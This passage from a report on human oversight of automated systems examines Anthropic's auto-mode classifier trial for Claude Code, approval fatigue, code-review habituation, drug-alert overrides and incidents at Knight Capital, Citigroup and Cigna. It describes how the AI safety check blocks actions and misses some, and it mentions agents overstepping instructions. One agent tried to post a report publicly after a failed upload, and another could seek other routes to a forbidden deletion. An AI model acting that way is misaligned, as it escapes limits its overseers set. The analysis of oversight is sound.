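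When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user is a gate when answering prompts and a switch in auto mode, where work continues unless the user interrupts it.

### A dangerous command in every session

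Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial that compared the two arrangements. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

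The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance could account for an error of only about two percentage points in either figure. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused six that the check had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

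| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These numbers also suggest that if a command had run only when both the check and the person allowed it, 110 dangerous commands would have run, compared with 116 under the check alone. The extra prompts would therefore have added almost no protection. People refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those that it missed, so the commands that got past the check were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

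An organisation might instead let the check flag commands and leave the final decision to a person. If the testers had answered as they did in the trial, they would have let 800 of the 937 flagged commands run. They might have looked harder at a prompt with a warning, but the trial did not include one. The refund shop works this way, so its protection depends on how the overseer responds to a flag.

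Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check blocked the same share throughout. This is the best available measurement of approval fatigue in people who check an AI agent, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when each tester would see it. The comparison is sound if the timing was random, but if it depended on how quickly someone worked, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

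Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The other 17% or so is already below the 20% catch rate that Turan assumed as the minimum for a tired reviewer. More breaks for reviewers would therefore prevent only some of the failures, and an organisation would also have to find out why people approve dangerous commands when they are fresh. The prompts may show too little, or people may expect from the start that whatever the agent proposes is fine.

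### How far the trial can be trusted

Anthropic sells the product that did well in the trial, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The change took effect on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on three of its subscription plans. By 12 November, according to the independent *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. A company with a stake in the result can still run a fair trial, but Anthropic chose to test clearly dangerous commands, and the check specifically targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

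The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would lose nothing by approving a command that deleted a test folder, and they may have guessed this. The trial therefore probably understates how often people would refuse a command that threatened their own work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is also unclear how well they could recognise a dangerous command, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but paid developers in its chart, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026).

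Real users also have an advantage over the check that people working on an assigned task lack, because they know what they meant. Anthropic had earlier tested the check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few actions the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes that awaits review) has not agreed to let it overwrite the history of the code, and would know this at once if they read the prompt. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent stress test of auto mode, Ji, Li and colleagues found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attributed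 the higher rate to a different workload rather than an error in Anthropic's figures.

The trial counted only missed dangers, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured false alarms separately, on 10,000 ordinary actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic employees, and the check blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

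None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the result. Even if people working on their own projects refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 41%, less than half of what the check caught.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model graded them for severity and for how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept the manual prompts may have done so because their work was riskier, for example if they had access to live databases. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems never flagged and accounts that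 had not agreed to share their data.

### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic reports from its usage records, which are separate from the trial, that ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but adds that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If three prompts in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so the approval rate alone cannot distinguish careful users from careless ones. The trial provides better evidence of how carefully people review, because every planted command deserved a refusal.

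The company's earlier article reported an approval rate of 93%, so the share of refusals has since more than halved. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the company may have changed how it counts. Many of its more cautious users may also have moved to auto mode, where they see few prompts.

Many users have reduced or turned off the approval prompts. One interactive session in four starts in bypass mode, and 62% of all users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for running Python or similar programs, which have nearly the same effect. It is unclear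 from Anthropic's wording whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of active users who have given the agent almost unlimited permission is somewhere between a quarter and a half.

The approval rate doesn't capture these choices. It covers only the prompts that still appear, and a user who has switched them off no longer refuses anything. It also doesn't distinguish a one-time approval from an answer that permanently silences the prompt.

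*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust. They can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so the researchers conclude that software should not infer from them that the user wants it to make the same decision in future. An allow-rule can turn a single approval given out of fatigue into a permanent permission. In the shop, an overseer who was behind on a busy Monday might tell the system to stop asking about refunds for missing parcels. Months later, the system would still be paying these refunds without review, including to the customer with nine missing parcels.

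### Plans and single actions

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its single actions. One explanation is that plans are easier to judge. Users know what they want to achieve and can tell whether a plan would achieve it, but a single command is hard to judge without knowing the steps around it. Reviewing a plan also takes one decision instead of dozens, so users get less tired from repetition.

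However, the gap would exist even if users scrutinised plans no more closely than commands, because a plan contains many steps. Suppose users object to each step 3% of the time, independently, and reject the plan if they object to any step. The chance of rejecting a plan with *n* steps is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches 39% at about 16 steps, not a large number for a plan to change a large program.

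Users may also reject a plan they consider safe because they want a different approach. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because nothing has happened yet, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. Users who ask for a plan may also be the ones who intend to read it. Finally, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts plans and displays of edited lines among the most informative forms of approval, so the content may matter more than the size of the unit being approved. A command that came with a list of the files it would delete might also get more refusals.

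Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in single-action prompts. Planting a dangerous step in a plan would show whether people notice danger there or mostly correct matters of taste. The loan experiment gives some reason for caution, since people gave up more of their correct judgements when a language model explained the advice in prose. An agent's plan is also prose written by a language model.

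Someone who reads a plan carefully still has not reviewed the agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check stopped it. A plan approved beforehand might have mentioned only the upload. A person can use a plan to judge the goal and the method, but something still has to check the actions the agent improvises when the method fails.

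In the shop, the nearest equivalent of a plan is a refund rule. Instead of approving 300 separate refunds, the overseer could approve one rule to refund any parcel that the courier has marked as lost, up to £40. Unlike the 20 unrelated refunds that the message described in three words each, refunds under one rule share a reason that the overseer can examine. Researchers have since built interfaces that let people edit an agent's plan as well as accept or reject it. The overseer would still need a way to find payments that the rule covers but should not, such as a refund for a parcel that the courier marked as lost and later delivered.

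### Reviewers of AI-written code

Developers also review AI-written code in larger units, as pull requests. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied whether reviewers become less careful as they do more of this work. They took 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The reviews covered about seven months of 2025. For each person, Yu and colleagues compared earlier reviews with later ones, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. They also divided each reviewer's history into tenths and pooled the results:

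| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests they looked at. Most of the other reviews contained only comments, so these approval rates are not comparable with the 97% for single prompts.

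Approval could have risen through habituation, where reviewers stop looking closely because nothing bad has happened, or through earned trust, where they learn that the agents' code is usually good and reasonably spend less effort on it. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two. Pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so easier work does not explain the change. Reviewers' own experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against a general shift over the year. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. People who reviewed the work of several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts, which makes it less likely that one improving product caused the rise.

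The main evidence for habituation is the drop in comments. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who approve more often because of earned trust would inspect as closely as before, while habituated reviewers would inspect less. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more (correlation −0.56).

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments depends on the faults a reviewer finds as well as the effort they make. If the agents' code improved, comments would fall and approvals would rise. Reviewers also have less reason to comment on a pull request they approve than on one they want changed, so the two trends may partly reflect the same change. It is also hard to separate the effect of experience from that of date, because reviewers gain experience as the year passes, and half of them did 17 reviews or fewer.

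The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a longer queue rather than slower reading, but they cannot measure how long anyone spent on the code. They acknowledge having no direct measure of code quality and cannot rule out that the agents earned reviewers' trust. Data on defects found after approval would help test that explanation, as would planting errors in the code. If reviewers caught fewer planted errors after a hundred reviews than after ten, better agents could not explain the drop.

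For teams that depend on such reviews, they suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person look at long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers changes in their own approval rate alongside later defects. A refund team could do the same from its log, but the log would have to include how long each reviewer looked at a request as well as who approved it. An audit might otherwise omit viewing time.

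### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have had a similar problem for much longer. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that it interacts badly with another drug the patient takes. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, usually by choosing a reason from a list. With approval prompts, the software proposes the action and the person checks it, but in both cases the quickest way to continue is to click past the message.

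*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-drug interaction alerts. It estimated that prescribers override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies between 55.4% and 95.7%. The review is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an override rate of 90%, a figure that includes hospitals that had already cut the number of alerts considerably.

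A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert, such as knowing that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or planning to test the patient's blood. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% in one study to more than 90% in another. That range is too wide to support any general statement about how often ignored alerts are dangerous, and only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes. The reasons doctors select for overriding are little help either, since a common one is "Will monitor".

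In the refund example, 85% of the flags are false alarms, so an overseer who dismissed 85% of them might be making no mistakes. An overseer who dismissed 85% at random would have the same override rate but would miss most of the real errors.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They discuss a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Tired doctors who dismissed everything would override all types of alert at similar rates, so the doctors in that study may instead have underestimated the danger these alerts warned of, perhaps because the design did not make it clear.

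If people are tired of alerts, the hospital should show fewer of them, but if they misjudge one type of alert, showing fewer could hide the dangerous cases, and stating severity more clearly would do more good. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline.

By that standard, the usage records of coding agents do not demonstrate fatigue, because nobody knows which approvals were appropriate. The code-review study has a baseline for each person and shows a decline over time, but it does not establish which approvals were wrong. Anthropic's trial does, and its fall from 17% to 5% comes closest to what Ray and colleagues ask for, although the trial compares different people within a single session.

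### Replace the reviewer or support the reviewer

Several large technology firms now argue against asking a person to approve every action. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compares approval prompts with alarms in an emergency room. A new nurse responds to every alarm but gets used to false ones and eventually misses a real emergency. He says people who review agents also start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

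Amazon instead holds people accountable without having them approve each step. Every agent has its own identity, and the log names the employee it acted for. That employee is responsible if the agent causes an outage. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. Brandwine admits none of this is foolproof. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to do it, and he reports better results from explaining to the agent why the action would cause harm.

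Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, describes a similar move in cybersecurity, where people go from approving actions to supervising a group of AI agents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to build their accumulated judgement into AI systems instead of adding a human checkpoint to every step. IBM calls reliance on a human in the loop "liability laundering", apparently because the person who clicked approve takes the blame for a system that others designed. It wants people to be accountable at every stage of development.

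OpenAI has changed its product in much the same way as Anthropic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a mode in which a second agent reviews the actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, this changes who reviews a request but does not widen the agent's permissions. If the second agent refuses, Codex has to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

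These firms sell AI agents or the computing services that run them, and approval prompts slow the agents down. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though these customers may already have been the most productive. Willison, an independent developer with no such product to sell, agrees that constant requests to click "OK" do not make people safe. But he points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial, and he wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

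Mitchell and colleagues accept that people oversee agents badly under current conditions, but think developers and employers should improve those conditions. Some of their proposals change the prompt, for example by asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds. Others reduce the number of prompts by reserving approval for consequential actions and letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all of it. Employers could also require breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. Someone who benefits when the agent's work is approved should not be the one approving it.

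They also propose planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did in its trial, but as a routine part of the job. An employer could give reviewers who miss errors a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. People may also dislike interfaces that make them think harder, even when those interfaces reduce over-reliance.

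They consider the objection that better explanations and logs would be enough, and reply that explanations depend on critical abilities that using AI weakens, and can themselves be wrong or make people trust the system too much. The loan experiment supports the last part of that reply. They also consider the objection that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems improve, and reply that failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people whose needs conflict.

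Anthropic's trial compared the automated check with people who had ordinary prompts and none of this support, so it does not show which side is right. Mitchell and colleagues do not test whether their proposals would raise the refusal rate enough to matter. Running the same trial with prompts that display a command's effects, or with a break after every 25 prompts, would help settle this. A reviewer with this support would need to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the check.

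The two sides partly agree. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks to handle whatever needs no judgement. They differ mainly over how ready the remaining human reviewer will be to step in. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval only after repeated blocks, so the user's first prompt in hours may come just when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge described the same difficulty among plant operators.

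The firms' solution also depends on whom a false alarm affects. When the check wrongly blocks a command, the coding agent tries another way, and the user may never know. If the shop's system refused every flagged refund, 89 honest customers an hour would have to complain to get their money back, so someone has to review those cases. The trial suggests that this person may do it badly. At six seconds a case, an overseer who answered prompts without a pause would reach the fiftieth in five minutes, and the testers who had answered that many refused only one dangerous command in twenty.

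## Incident reports: trading errors and claims denied in bulk

Testers in Anthropic's trial could do no damage by approving a dangerous command, but staff at two trading firms and a US health insurer were working with real money. At the trading firms, Knight Capital and Citigroup, software sent unwanted orders to stock exchanges before anyone understood what was happening. At the insurer, Cigna, doctors signed denials of claims that an algorithm had picked out. Staff in all three cases used structured interfaces.

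The evidence is stronger for the trading firms than for Cigna. Financial regulators investigated both firms and published detailed findings, although both firms settled and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The Cigna case rests on journalists' reading of internal documents, interviews with former employees and an ongoing lawsuit.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest public account of its failure is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges.

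SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. On that server, the setting started Power Peg, and the counter no longer stopped it.

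After the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. That is roughly 89,000 trades a minute, compared with 30 decisions a minute in the refund system.

Staff had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

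After the market opened, senior staff noticed on PMON, the firm's main risk monitor, that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but PMON did not display limits, so staff had to know them. PMON also raised no alerts, and its figures lagged and became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Because the account pooled positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

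PMON had no link to the software that sent orders, so nobody could stop the trading from that screen. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This started the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

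By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013, *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule*).

The SEC could reconstruct from Knight's records which server failed, how many orders set off the fault and what the ignored emails contained. It found much less about how the firm had judged its own safeguards. Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong, and the firm had not properly documented its first assessment of them, so later reviewers could not see what the assessment had missed. The SEC's order also describes the engineers' failed repair but not their reasons for it.

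### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London trading business intended to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The usual alternative tool for building such an order was unavailable, so the trader typed it directly into the order management system, PTE. One field took the value in dollars and another the number of index units. The trader entered 58 million in the second field, a mistake the software was supposed to catch. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

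According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader then checked one field on the screen, which should have shown the units multiplied by their price. The price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field read −58,000,000, which looked like the expected sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

PTE next displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings. Only 18 lines were visible, and reading the rest would have meant scrolling through about 40 screenfuls. The list mixed soft blocks with hard blocks, which a trader could not override. There were 65 hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom, and because of the missing price it read "Due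 to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

The pop-up offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader pressed the first without scrolling. A second box then gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". That was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The software's own limits stopped most of the order, but not all of it:

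| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm had instructions to spread the sales over the day, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute. The sales coincided with a fall in several European indices, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

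Two groups of staff should have been watching. The desk that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and another desk had taken over at 08:48. Within six seconds of the start, its screen received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all from one trader. Staff there did not escalate the alerts; they were answering clients' questions about the falling market, ringing other trading desks and reading the news to find the cause. The second group used a monitoring system that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. This group emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when it got no reply.

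The trader noticed the problem at 09:07 on opening a risk screen. The client's trade should have appeared as a holding of just over $1 billion, but the screen showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, "after several attempts", cancelled the order at 09:10:30. About three quarters of the delay came before anyone had noticed the problem, close to the share Cummings and Mitchell found in their harder drone sessions, although one incident isn't enough to confirm a proportion.

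The trader recognised the problem because the screen contradicted a definite expectation. The monitoring staff had no such figure to compare with their alerts.

An earlier incident at the firm suggests that traders had stopped taking the pop-up seriously. In November 2020 a trader closed a similar warning in PTE, and an order went out with the wrong price limits, causing a minor loss. The trader explained that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate. This looks like approval fatigue, but the PRA doesn't give the counts of warnings and overrides needed to measure it.

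In another, much faster failure at Citigroup, in May 2021, a program began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock. A software fault had disabled the control that should have detected duplicates, so no alert appeared, and the stock exchange spotted the problem. Support staff needed another desk's approval to cancel the order, and they stopped it 18 minutes after the exchange had noticed. By then the program had generated more than a million orders.

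The records of the 2022 incident let the regulators time most of it to the minute and some of it to the second. They show which button the trader pressed, but not whether the trader read the figure of $196 billion beside it. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported with The Capitol Forum. The article describes PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. An algorithm compares each claim with Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. When the two do not match, a doctor employed by the company signs the denial.

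Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is enough time to read about five words at the average reading speed Brysbaert calculated. One former Cigna doctor said it took "10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second each. A single doctor signed 121,000 denials in the first two months of the year, which would have taken about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

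Accounts of what the doctors saw conflict. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patients' records or use their medical judgement. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not offer another.

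Cigna said doctors did not have to approve a denial if they disagreed with the algorithm. But the company gave them an incentive to approve denials by sending them a monthly spreadsheet showing how quickly they had cleared their PXDX cases. ProPublica does not report how often doctors refused to sign.

Correction usually depended on the patient appealing. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test in the autumn of 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records contained no earlier evidence of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision in June 2022, seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

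Cigna expected about 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. Customers of American insurers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to a broadcast on the public station OPB. A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence of how many denials were right.

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". The company said it created the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that describing it as a way for doctors to reject claims without examining them was "incorrect". It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. The former executive who developed PXDX defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

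Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. On 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim, for benefits under their insurance plans, and removed half of the named plaintiffs for lack of standing. He allowed two claims to continue, one alleging that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and the other that it broke California's unfair competition law. The patients argue that state law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary.

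A *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) left two named plaintiffs on 12 August 2026. Twelve days later, the parties reported in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed allowing until March 2027 for arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The judge has not ruled on whether the reviews were lawful, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

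Cigna's internal spreadsheets show how many denials each doctor signed and how quickly, but not what the doctor looked at before signing or how many denials were wrong. A signature on a letter usually suggests that someone considered the case, but the timing data cast doubt on that here. Cigna had these data because it was measuring its doctors' productivity.

### Which changes might have helped

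Regulators named some of the missing safeguards. The rest of this comparison is inference, because nobody has rerun these events with a different interface.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by checking the installation a second time or by including the 97 emails in its system monitoring. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A screen could show this comparison as a single ratio with an alarm, and the ratio would have been far outside its normal range within moments of the market opening.

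Displaying the $2 million limit beside the position would have shown staff how serious the problem was, but at the average pace of the faulty trading, the position would have passed that limit in about a second. Only an automatic stop could have acted in that time, and Knight already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

A conversational interface might have helped Knight's staff in the almost hour and a half they had before the market opened. Someone who saw the emails could have asked which servers were producing the error and what had changed on them that week. The answer might have led to the eighth server, provided that the assistant could look up which code was on each machine and that someone had thought to ask about the emails.

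After the market opened, conversation would have been far too slow, because SMARS made about 37,000 trades in the time a 25-second exchange with an assistant would have taken. An assistant could also have made the engineers' mistake of removing the recently installed code, since that is an obvious response to a new fault. The engineers needed to disconnect the router before investigating.

According to the FCA, a hard block on the total value of an order would have cancelled all of the trader's order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and the firm added one in London, set at $4 billion, within two weeks of the incident. That would stop a repeat, but a $3.9 billion order, 67 times what the trader intended, would still pass.

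Better presentation of the warnings would probably have helped less. The firm could have put the total at the top, grouped the 711 lines by cause and refused to continue without a price. But the second box had only a few figures, including the $196 billion, and the trader still clicked "OK". A stronger design would ask the trader to type the expected total before seeing the calculated one, and would block the order if the two were far apart. A similar contradiction alerted the trader at 09:07.

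In a conversational interface, the trader might have written "sell $58 million of European shares", which states the unit and avoids the risk of filling in the wrong field. But the system would still have needed a working price to calculate the order, and a written summary for the trader to confirm could have gone unread, like the second box.

Conversation could have been more useful to the covering desk. Its staff were already asking people what had moved the market. If they had asked an assistant whether any of the firm's own orders were large enough to do it, they might have found the answer in their own alerts. But they did not suspect their own firm at first. A display that combined the 284 alerts into one row, with the trader's name and a total of $189 billion, would not have required them to.

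At Cigna, the obvious structured change would be to show doctors one claim at a time with the patient's record, and to stop them from signing in batches. Cigna had not done so because PXDX saved money by avoiding that work. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time labour of about 78 doctors for two months.

A quicker approach would be to review the list, since it decides the outcome of each claim before a doctor sees it. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then, it had paid every claim for the test without review. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. A doctor could have checked a random sample of 300 of those denials in 25 hours, spending five minutes on each patient's record. As with the refunds, a sample of that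 size would very probably have included an error if one denial in a hundred was wrong. Cigna could also have reported the share of each doctor's denials that it reversed on appeal alongside the doctor's speed, although so few people appeal that this would miss most mistakes.

A language model could summarise each patient's record for the doctor. At 60 words a claim, reading the summaries for two months of denials would take about 1,250 hours, while the doctors apparently spent 100. The loan experiment also suggests that a fluent summary of the reasons for a denial might make doctors more willing to accept it. Conversation might be more useful to patients, who could ask which rule had caused the refusal and what evidence would reverse it. The only reason given in the first letter van Terheyden received was that the test was not "medically necessary".

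### What incident reports leave out

There is seldom an investigation when an overseer stops a faulty system in its first minute. Disaster reports therefore describe cases where oversight failed, and are weak evidence of how often it works. The Citigroup notices include some successes, such as the hard blocks that stopped $248 billion of the order, but the regulators published the notices only because other controls failed.

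Incident reports leave out the times an interface worked, which makes it hard to judge any of its features. Traders at Citigroup may have overridden the same pop-up thousands of times without harm, and other firms may have avoided errors by luck despite worse pop-ups. To learn how much a long list of warnings raises the risk, researchers would need to compare error rates at similar desks with and without one. Records of near misses, including small losses like the one in November 2020, could partly substitute for that comparison.

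Hindsight also makes the right safeguard look obvious, because investigators can identify the one limit or check that would have stopped the incident, while staff beforehand had to choose among many possible failures. The SEC criticised Knight for drawing too narrow a lesson from an incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. A firm that responded to the Citigroup case only by redesigning its pop-ups would make the same mistake.

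These cases also can't settle whether chat is better or worse than a dashboard. They show how structured displays fail, but nobody in them used a conversational interface to oversee the system. Sudden losses are also much more likely to come to light than slow ones. Knight's losses were public the same day, while Cigna had been using its review system for more than a decade before ProPublica obtained the spreadsheets.

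## What rules require: records, alarm limits and stop controls

What outsiders could learn about the decisions at Citigroup and Cigna depended largely on what the firms' software had recorded. Laws, trading rules and engineering standards now specify some of what such software must record, how soon it must warn people, and how people must be able to stop it.

### One refusal in the log

Suppose the refund system refuses a customer £40 for a kettle. The customer wrote that the parcel never came, but the courier recorded a delivery. Because of the contradiction, the case goes to the overseer, who lets the refusal stand. Three weeks later the customer complains, and another employee pays. A structured log could hold the case like this:

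| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and time | No. 48213, 4 March, 10:14:07 |
| Inputs | One kettle, £40; reason "never arrived"; courier scan "delivered", 2 March, 14:12; signature empty |
| Rule and model version | Refund rule 14, version 3; model of 1 February |
| Outcome | Refused |
| Confidence | 0.91 |
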